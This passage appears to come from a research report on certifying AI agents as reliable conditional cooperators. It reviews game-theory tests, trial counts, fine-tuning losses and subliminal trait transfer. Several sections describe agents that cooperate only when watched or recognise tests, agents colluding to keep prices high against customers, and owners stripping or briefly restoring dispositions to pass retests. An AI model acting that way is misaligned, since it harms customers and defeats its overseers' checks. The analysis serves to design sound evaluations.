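| Always helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Helps for ten rounds, then never again | Helps, then stops | Keeps helping | Helps, then stops |
| Refuses once, then helps again | May pause, then resumes | Keeps helping | May pause, then resumes |
| Known helper, met once in private | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

A plain defector refuses to help even a partner that always helps. Testers can identify an unconditional cooperator because it keeps helping a partner that starts defecting, and an agent that cooperates only while watched because it stops helping when the meeting is private.

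Resuming cooperation after a mistake matters because mistakes add up. If two agents each refuse by accident in 1 percent of rounds and neither ever forgives, 63 percent of such pairs will stop cooperating within 50 rounds.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports how often models cooperated after their partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round. Its 25 models played against fixed strategies, and some also played one another:

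| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash look like conditional cooperators, but these figures do not show how quickly either resumes cooperating once a partner starts helping again. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested models against partners that switched strategy mid-game and found that the models adjusted within a few rounds.

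Rates like those in the table can also mislead. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in the first round and then repeats its choice for the rest of a ten-round game, ignoring its partner. If the partner copies the agent's previous move, the agent will help in 90 percent of rounds after its partner helped and in none after its partner refused. The agent looks like a strict conditional cooperator, but only the partner is responding to the other's moves. The certifier can avoid this error by including partners that help or refuse at random.

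The error is realistic. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated the two influences in five commercial models and found that each model's own previous move affected its next move more than its partner's move did. They also warn that ten rounds are too few to identify the rule an agent follows.

The final round of a game with a known end is much like the private meeting, since the partner can no longer respond. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of games through round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round ten. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro may be a good partner in a long relationship with no fixed end, but a certificate for single deals should exclude it unless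 a stake deters it from defecting.

A simpler first check is to ask the agent what it would do. In a prompt from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. The experimenters vary the others' stated contribution from 0 to 20, and a conditional cooperator's contribution should rise with it. Researchers used the same method to sort the 96 human subjects described earlier, but an agent's answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than its conduct in a game.

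### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent defects against cooperators with probability p in each independent trial. The probability that it never defects in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a defection, the certifier can say with 95 percent confidence that the defection rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

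After 300 trials without a defection, the agent may still defect in up to 1 percent of deals. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand copies would average ten defections per round. Lowering this bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials without a defection.

A rule that fails an agent for a single defection also rejects many good agents. An agent that defects once in a thousand deals has a 26 percent chance of failing a 300-trial test, and such errors make the label less attractive to honest owners. The certifier could instead run 775 trials and allow up to three defections, which supports the same 1 percent bound but fails the good agent less than 1 percent of the time.

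Harder trials can provide far more evidence than additional easy ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for tests that look for harmful outputs. Applied to cooperation, suppose one trial is so tempting that 90 percent of defectors defect in it, but only 10 percent of cooperators do. A cooperator is then nine times as likely as a defector to pass. By Kaur's calculation, about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts would provide the same evidence if defectors fail 0.1 percent of the time and cooperators 0.05 percent. But a trial in which both types defect equally often can't distinguish them, however many defections it produces.

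### Repeating one prompt

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and 300 runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If an agent always helps when a deal concerns data cleaning but always defects when it concerns advertising, running the data-cleaning prompt 300 times would show a lot about how the agent acts on that prompt but would not reveal the defections.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found this kind of clustering in safety tests. When the experimenters ran each prompt three times, 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, while several prompts failed all three times.

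Statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If the certifier runs ten prompts 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, its 300 trials count as about 19 independent ones. Even if the agent never defects in them, the upper bound on its defection rate is then about 14 percent instead of 1 percent. Rounds within a game are also correlated, so the certifier should count each game as one trial.

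Using 300 different prompts solves this problem only if they resemble the deals the agent will make. The bound applies to the mix of situations tested, and an owner who wants to exploit others can look for situations the test left out.

### Changing the stakes and the description

In theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number does not change anyone's choices, because it only changes the units. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and the cooperation rate changed in all five models. Grok 4.20's rate varied most, from 27 to 91 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37 and 45 percent.

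Kundu and colleagues multiplied payoffs by 3 and by 10 in their games with similarity scores and saw no important difference. This may be compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who found the largest changes at small scales and no consistent pattern above the original scale. A certifier should therefore include deals worth fractions of a unit in the test, especially if agents will trade in cents or fractions of a cryptocurrency.

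Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction. At larger scales, the instructions had the intended effect on Claude and Gemini, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish.

Evidence is mixed on whether the story used to present a game changes how much models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 percentage points, but the estimate relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the models' main behaviour, though it ran the new version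 only once. A certifier cannot assume that wording has no effect, so it has to test each agent with several descriptions of the same deal.

### Why a model cooperates

An agent that cares about its partner and one that protects its reputation can make the same choices in a test and different ones afterwards. Perrault and Wilder propose four ways to tell these motives apart from behaviour alone:

| What the experimenter changes | How to interpret the result |
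|---|---|
| Whether cooperation can pay off later, for example by making choices public | More cooperation points to self-interest |
| The reward, from credits to kinds of task the model prefers | Giving up preferred tasks for a partner points to concern for it, because tasks are less useful later than credits |
| The partner's description, but not its usefulness | A change points to concern for the partner; no change is inconclusive |
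| The partner's description and its usefulness | No change points away from self-interest; a change is inconclusive |

Each interpretation depends on an assumption, for example that making choices public does not also change how much a model cares about its partner. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several designs.

They tried these designs in the experiment described earlier, where models chose between packages of tasks that paid credits to themselves and a partner. Each model also paid 10 credits per round to keep running, and shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters described the partner in different ways, including as the model's "continuation" or its "fork". Both words meant a copy with the same weights and conversation history, and the two descriptions were otherwise equivalent.

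When choices were private, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a partner's credits the same weight as its own if the partner was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and gave other partners' credits less weight. In another choice, the model could take the one credit it needed to keep running, or shut down so that its partner received 10,000. It often chose to shut down for a "continuation" but almost never for a "fork". Since the two were equally useful to it, Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern for partners that seem close to itself.

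GPT-5.6 Sol gave partners more credits and more of their preferred tasks when its choices were public, which suggests that it was also protecting its reputation. Making choices public did not make it more willing to shut down for a partner, or less willing to let a partner shut down. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mix of motives. It protected partners from shutdown about equally often in public and in private, but in public it was more generous with credits and tasks towards models unlike itself.

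Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly every partner's credits as equal to its own, let itself be shut down to keep partners running, and usually accepted worse tasks so that partners got better ones. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a partner be shut down if that partner was said to spend its spare credits on video games. Making Fable's choices public had little effect on them, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that self-interest explains little of its cooperation.

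Under the repeated-evaluation prompt described earlier, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both became much less cooperative. Under the same prompt, Fable favoured its own copies over other models when dividing credits, but it also became more willing to let a copy shut down in exchange for credits.

For a certifier, the main gap in this experiment is that no partner ever defected, so the results don't show whether Fable is a conditional cooperator or an unconditional one that mimics would exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous in public than in private, so a test needs to include private choices too.

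Reading the models' reasoning would not be a reliable shortcut. Perrault and Wilder found that several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. GLM 5.3's full reasoning was more informative but still left some changes unexplained.

### Exact copies under new instructions

An exact copy of a certified model can defect if its owner gives it new instructions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared strategies from the same model with an aggressive and a cooperative attitude. Against cooperative opponents, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperation rate was 2.5 percent with the aggressive attitude and 100 percent with the cooperative one. For Claude 4.6, the rates were 30 and 99 percent.

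The certificate therefore has to cover both the weights and the instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on agents that make market decisions, proposes tying each certificate to a fixed prompt template. Additional instructions, further training or direct changes to the model's internal activity would void the certificate, much as modifying a product usually voids its safety certification.

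Owners need to update products, budgets and deadlines, so a completely fixed prompt would be impractical. A certifier could fix the wording, leave blanks for these details, and test the agent with many different entries. But the certifier can't fix what partners write, and their messages also become part of the agent's prompt. Some test partners should therefore try to talk the agent into defecting, for example by describing the deal as a contest.

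### When an agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell a test from a real deal could cooperate only in the test. The position paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. The 3/n bound doesn't rule this out, because even thousands of clean trials show only how the agent behaves when it believes someone is testing it.

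Perrault and Wilder counted how often models mentioned that their situation might be a test or otherwise artificial. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 percent of responses in the private setting and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, the figures rose to only 46 and 29 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the possibility in four of 400 responses across all settings. A model can therefore be told that it is being tested and not mention it.

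The position paper recommends keeping test material off the public internet and replacing it often, so that developers cannot train models to pass. It also suggests examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. A certifier could build trials from records of real deals and continue unannounced checks after granting the label. A stake that covers real deals would also help.

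### Cooperation at the customer's expense

The main objection to the label is that agents may cooperate with one another at the expense of users or customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Two competing sellers, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping prices high and "defecting" means undercutting the other. If both are conditional cooperators, they could keep prices high by matching each other's prices and punishing any cut. A label that helped such agents find each other would help them form a cartel.

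The position paper gives evidence that agents can reach such an outcome without any agreement. Two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, each seeing past prices and its own sales and profit. Each unit cost $1 to produce, the competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. Told only to maximise profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average, 13 percent above the competitive price. This raised their profits 44 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

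Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90, and the firms earned less because they sold fewer units. The model's reasoning also revealed little about how collusive its pricing was. When the experimenters altered the model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less collusive, its profit gain ranged from 1 to 78 percent, but a language model that read the reasoning always put the probability of collusion between 32 and 34 percent.

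The experiment used a small model in a simple market, and the position paper found that GPT-5.4 was better at following instructions not to collude. The paper also addresses the objection that firms can already match each other's prices lawfully if they make no agreement. According to the paper, the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain, which may not be true of AI agents. The experiment shows that collusion is a real danger, but not how often stronger agents would collude.

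A certificate can specify whom an agent cooperates with and on what. For the supplier in the opening example, it could cover careful work for buyers and exclude coordinating prices with rivals. The certifier would then check that the agent does honest work for a buyer that reports its usage honestly, and that it undercuts a rival that keeps its price high, even if the rival offers to reciprocate. A donation game with an outsider tests the same distinction. If helping a partner would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 3 but lower a customer's by 5, the agent should refuse.

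The position paper says certifiers should test agents against copies of themselves and against both collusive and competitive partners, because an agent can behave differently in a mixed group than among copies. In the paper's experiments, steering only some of the agents in a market towards competition lowered prices less than steering all of them. Tests against copies are particularly important because rival firms may well use the same model, and Claude Fable 5.1 favoured copies of itself in one of Perrault and Wilder's settings.

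The position paper contrasts narrow certificates, which cover one product, prompt, price range and region, with broad ones, which cover a model across many uses. A narrow certificate is easier to support with tests but has to be renewed whenever the business changes. A broad one is more convenient but needs evidence that the agent can tell a customer from a competitor in situations the certifier never tested.

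Enforcement is harder for collusion than for ordinary defection. A cheated partner has a reason to complain and claim the stake, but colluding agents both gain, so neither owner will report the other. The certifier would have to accept complaints from customers and compare prices with those that competition would produce, which is difficult in real markets because nobody knows the exact demand.

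## What fine-tuning does to a certified disposition

A certifier tests one model, but the owner often trains that model further, for example on a company's support conversations or code. The population model above uses an assumed loss rate, with a tenth of cooperative models' successors losing the disposition in each generation. How much retesting a label needs depends on the real rate.

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how fine-tuning affects a certified disposition to cooperate. Researchers would have to train a model to cooperate conditionally, test it, fine-tune it on unrelated work and test it again. Some studies measure cooperation at successive stages of training, but in models that were never trained to cooperate. Others train a model to cooperate but don't fine-tune it further. Much more evidence exists on whether models keep refusing harmful requests after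 fine-tuning.

### Cooperation at successive stages of training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared three published versions of each of seven small open-weight models. The base version had only learned to predict text. Developers had fine-tuned the second on example answers, and had then trained the third on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds. One of the games was a donation game for three, in which helping gave the other two players between 1.1 and 2.4 times its cost in total. These are the shares of decisions to help when players could see the last 40 rounds:

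| Model family | Base | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Average | 54% | 14% | 10% |

The drop is large, but the base models were probably not conditional cooperators. On average, they helped equally often whether the benefit to others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the cost of helping. SmolLM2's base version chose the cooperative option more than 99 percent of the time in all five games where players had identical roles, which looks more like a tendency to pick one answer than a response to partners. The results still suggest that a certifier should test the version an owner will run, because a test of an earlier version may be a poor predictor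 of its behavior.

These results also matter for how to retest. When players could see 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation across six games fell by 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 in the second versions and 11 in the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that one agent may stop cooperating after a defection, its partner may do the same, and neither may readily resume. A retest with short histories would miss this. Testing only single decisions can also mislead. In a public goods game, the third versions contributed 9 percentage points more often than the second in a single decision, but 1 percentage point less often in repeated play.

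For one family, Nemotron-Cascade, Liu and colleagues followed seven stages. The last three trained the model on mathematics, programming and software repair, which makes them the nearest available case of fine-tuning on unrelated work. The last column shows how far cooperation fell across the range of payoffs, from those most favourable to cooperation to those least favourable:

| Stage | Average cooperation in five games | Fall as payoffs worsen (points) |
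|---|---|---|
| Base | 46% | 5 |
| Example answers | 45% | 12 |
| Human preferences | 39% | 13 |
| Following instructions | 53% | 1 |
| Mathematics | 54% | 7 |
| Programming | 53% | 13 |
| Software repair | 52% | 13 |

Cooperation barely changed during the last three stages, but the model apparently became more sensitive to payoffs. A certifier that compared only overall cooperation rates would have missed this. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model family and the payoff figures varied considerably between runs.

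### Models trained to cooperate

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained something close to a conditional cooperator. They had Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied its previous move. The model's payoffs in the game didn't count toward its reward, but it lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. It soon almost never did this.

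Tennant and colleagues then tested the model in that game and four others, with new names for the two actions and a partner that moved at random. The model almost never defected after its partner cooperated, and mostly defected after its partner defected. But when they kept the original names and swapped their meanings, its behaviour changed. The model had partly learned a rule about the two words, so a certifier that always used the same words would overestimate how general the disposition was.

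Some models were also trained to be selfish for 500 episodes and then trained on a moral reward for another 500. The selfish strategy faded only partly during training, though in later tests these models played much like those trained on moral rewards from the start. None of the six training schedules put the moral reward before the selfish one or added unrelated tasks afterwards, so they don't show how long a cooperative rule lasts.

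How widely such training carries over may depend on the game. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model only on numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive settings. Repeated public goods games had this effect, but two-player reciprocity games, which are closer to the deals a cooperation certificate would cover, did not.

### Refusal as a stand-in

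Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on entirely harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

The loss can be fast. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered as many as 85.7 percent of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In a separate comparison, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10 percent.

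The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests. Guo and colleagues read out each layer's prediction for the next word. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Making the model begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase halved the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) without any retraining. A few safety examples also restored refusal.

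Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that wording matters. They taught some models to refuse with a fixed sentence and others to explain what was wrong with each particular request, then fine-tuned all of them further. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a safe answer. The last column divides the share after further fine-tuning by the share before it:

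| Model | Refusals | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed sentence | 51% | 25% | 50% |
| | Specific explanation | 71% | 41% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed sentence | 76% | 14% | 18% |
| | Specific explanation | 89% | 30% | 33% |

Models trained to explain their refusals kept more of what they had learned than models trained on a fixed refusal, but they still lost a large part of it. Zhang and colleagues think a fixed refusal is fragile because it is largely unconnected to the rest of the model's language. In another of their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary unrelated sentence. If this carries over to cooperation, an agent trained to explain its choice in each deal may keep cooperating longer than one trained to output "cooperate".

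Refusal may nonetheless be a poor guide to cooperation, because it depends heavily on a few words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identified 50 tokens that safety training had made more likely, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in a model without safety training cut the success rate of attacks on it from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while doing the same for random tokens made almost no difference. Conditional cooperation has no such stock phrases, because the right choice depends on what the partner has done.

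The training data also affect refusal and cooperation differently. Harmless examples mostly show a model doing what the user asks, which works against refusal, but many don't involve dealing with a partner. This could explain why Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation hardly changed during training on mathematics and code. Data from hard-nosed sales negotiations might have a very different effect.

### Losses in public fine-tunes

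Laboratory experiments often look for conditions that break a model, so they may overstate the typical loss. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, filtered them by keyword, had a language model score their descriptions, and picked a varied set by hand. For the main comparison, they kept two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and ran 15 benchmarks totaling 12,538 prompts.

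Eleven of the models descend from an instruction-tuned parent. The safety score is the average share of harmful prompts that a model did not comply with, and the last column is the change in how often it accepted harmless requests that merely look suspicious:

| Successor | Change in safety score (points) | Change in acceptance of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
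| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| DynaGuard | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Most of these changes are far smaller than the collapse that Guo and colleagues produced. The model in the last row became safer but also refused many more harmless requests, so one score is not enough. Similarly, a successor that no longer helped anyone would score well on a cooperation test that checked only whether it stops helping defectors.

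Few simple signs predict which successor will lose its safety training. Guo and colleagues compared sets of 100 examples chosen at random, for strong conflict with safety training, or for weak conflict, and all three sets did comparable damage. Han and Takahashi found that neither the stated task nor a safety note in a model's description reliably predicted the loss. They also compared each model's internal direction for refusal with its parent's. Sushi-Coder's was almost identical, yet its safety score fell by 13.5 points. A certifier would therefore have to test behaviour instead of relying on descriptions or a quick look at the weights.

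### Preserving a disposition by replay

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can try to prevent the loss while it trains on a customer's data. Alssum and colleagues compared several methods for this, and the best was Dark Experience Replay, which works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the company stores a fixed number of harmful prompts. For each, it also stores the scores (logits) that the safety-trained model gives to the possible next tokens, before the model converts them into probabilities.
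2. At each training step, it computes the usual error on the customer's data.
3. It also runs some of the stored prompts through the current model and measures how far the new scores are from the stored ones.
4. It adds the two errors together and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

In symbols, the company minimises

L = L_customer + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) is the current model's scores for a stored prompt x, z is the stored scores, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts.

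The same method could be used for cooperation. Suppose a certified agent facing a cooperative partner gives "help" a score of 3 and "refuse" a score of 0, so that it helps 95 percent of the time. If training on code lowers the first score to 1, the agent helps only 73 percent of the time. The squared difference is (3 − 1)² = 4, which adds 2 to the error when λ = 0.5, so the next update tends to push the score back towards 3. Unlike an ordinary list of correct answers, the scores record how strongly the agent preferred to help.

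The stored deals used for replay would have to include deals with defectors as well as cooperators. Otherwise the agent would keep its habit of helping but forget when to stop.

Alssum and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Replay left the models less willing to answer harmful requests than standard fine-tuning did, even when the customer's data contained harmful examples, and it preserved their performance on the new task. However, the company has to store the prompts and do extra computation at every training step. It also has to control the training, which it cannot do once an owner has downloaded the weights.

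Methods for preserving a disposition during fine-tuning rarely preserve it completely. Wang and colleagues keep a model's confidence in its safety tokens close to the original during fine-tuning and leave other tokens mostly unconstrained. Accuracy on the new task was comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Attack success fell to between 5.75 and 9.27 percent on one benchmark but was still between 13.5 and 29.5 percent on another.

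Han and Takahashi instead repair models after fine-tuning. They extract a direction associated with safe answers from the parent and add it to the weights of its descendants. In the Llama family, this raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points that fine-tuning had removed. A certifier could offer a similar repair to an owner whose model fails a retest, but it would first have to find a direction associated with conditional cooperation.

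### From a survey to a transmission rate

To calculate a transmission rate, the certifier first has to decide how much a successor can lose and still count as keeping the disposition. Applied to the eleven public fine-tunes, different limits give very different answers:

| Largest acceptable fall in safety score | Successors that kept the disposition | Transmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 11 | 27% |
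| 2 points | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| 5 points | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| 10 points | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| 15 points | 11 of 11 | 100% |

With a limit of 5 points, 27 percent of successors lose the disposition (m = 0.27). If mimics grow at 1.2 as before, the certifier must remove more than 39 percent of them per generation, compared with 25 percent when m was 0.1. The selection benefit in the opening example falls from 27 to about 22 additional cooperators per 100 new models.

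Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random and independent sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 39 to 94 percent, and the required removal rate would fall from about 68 to 22 percent across that range. But Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so the sample is not random, and all eleven descend from two parents, so they are not independent.

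The conversion also assumes that cooperation survives fine-tuning about as well as refusal does, that one public fine-tune corresponds to one generation, and that every successor matters equally. The last assumption could be badly wrong, because one popular successor may have far more running copies than the other ten combined.

The transmission rate is the share of successors that stay safe, and it can't be inferred from the average share of safe answers they keep. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B kept a third of its safe answers when it had learned to give specific explanations. That doesn't mean a third of its successors would stay safe, because if every successor kept a third of its safe answers, the transmission rate would be zero under any strict limit.

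### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

An owner who fine-tunes a model for customer support may weaken its cooperation without intending to or noticing. They have no reason to resist a retest, and might gladly pay for replay or a repair. But they are more likely to notice a loss of cooperation that reduces earnings. If the agent stops refusing defectors, it loses money, so someone will probably investigate. If it starts exploiting labelled partners, it earns more than before, and the owner may not suspect a problem. Accidental losses that nobody corrects will therefore tend to produce mimics.

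Other owners will remove the disposition on purpose. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o into a "rational" player and a "moral" one. Users call both the same way they call the original. Tennant and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics card, adjusting a number of parameters equal to about 5 percent of the model's total. An owner could use the same method with a reward for exploiting cooperators.

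Replay can offer some protection if the owner has to use a fine-tuning service, since it also helped when customers' data contained harmful examples. But an owner who has the weights can fine-tune without replay and so avoid that protection entirely.

The survey of public models probably mixes accidental and deliberate loss. The names "Abliterated" and "hh_harmful" suggest that someone deliberately removed refusals from one model and trained the other on harmful data. Both lost less than 3 points, so they count as having kept the disposition under the 5-point limit. Without them, the loss rate is 6 of 9, or 67 percent. That figure is closer to a rate of accidental loss, but it doesn't measure how many owners would try to remove cooperation if a label made exploitation profitable.

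A dishonest owner could also exploit the ease of repair that Guo and colleagues found. If a few examples can restore a disposition, the owner can restore it before a scheduled retest and remove it afterwards. The certifier would need to check the agent in use without warning and confirm that it is still running the weights that passed.

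## Distillation and chains of successor models

A fine-tuned successor starts from the certified model's weights, but a distilled student learns only from the model's outputs. If those outputs include deals with cooperators and defectors, the student can learn conditional cooperation by imitation. A student can also pick up its teacher's dispositions from unrelated outputs, so a developer may pass on cooperation or defection without knowing it.

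### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pick up another model's traits by training on data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main experiment, they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. Asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, the original model chose the owl 12 percent of the time and the trained copy more than 60 percent. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

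A harmful trait passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. They then had it solve school mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions that a language model judged harmless. Student models trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

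A teacher's preferences usually pass to a student only if the two share a base model. Among four OpenAI models, preferences passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting point. The teacher's numbers also had no effect when Cloud and colleagues put them in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them.

### Why a shared base model matters

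Cloud and colleagues prove that imitating a teacher on any data moves a student towards the teacher, provided both start from the same weights and the training steps are small. The argument is simplest for a squared error. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number task then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. Training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

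Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative, and is zero only if the teacher's training left its number outputs unchanged.

For example, suppose a model's number outputs depend on the sum of two weights, and its liking for owls depends on the first weight alone. Training on owls raises the teacher's first weight by 0.2, so the sum rises by 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the new sum raises each weight by 0.1, and acquires half of the teacher's added liking for owls. In a model with a different base, other weights may control the liking for owls, so matching the numbers need not change that liking. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the effect, which may be too small to notice.

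Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt about loving an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. This direction is called a steering vector, because adding it to an ordinary model's activity steers the model towards that animal. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, its students hardly acquired the preference. Steering vectors also failed to make the model prefer four of the 16 animals tested, and students did not acquire preferences for those four either.

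Conditional cooperation may not pass through unrelated data intact, because a single direction may poorly represent a rule that depends on the partner. In that case, the student might inherit only a general tendency to help. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Developers often fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

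W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices. Their width r, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, training at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA fine-tuning. In their experiments with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for owls at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

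Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models, but they interpret this differently. Their fully fine-tuned students could still learn a teacher's steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently, so they think the mechanism is general but usually too weak to notice without LoRA. In their tests, it also needed an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the updates to each weight separately, although another group has reported success without one.

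The two groups largely agree on what happens in open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and these don't settle the matter because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. A certifier should assume that hidden transfer is possible whenever a developer uses LoRA, which is common because it costs less than full fine-tuning.

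### A preference for owls over ten generations

These experiments stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, continued for ten generations:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 questions and answers, in which every answer named the owl. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation.
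3. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on those answers, using LoRA at rank 16.
4. This student then wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on.

They ran three such lineages and asked each model 20 new questions, three times each, that had it choose an animal. They also measured how far training had shifted each student's internal activity in the direction of the teachers' shift. To keep this measure independent, they took the direction for each lineage from the other two lineages' teachers.

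| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
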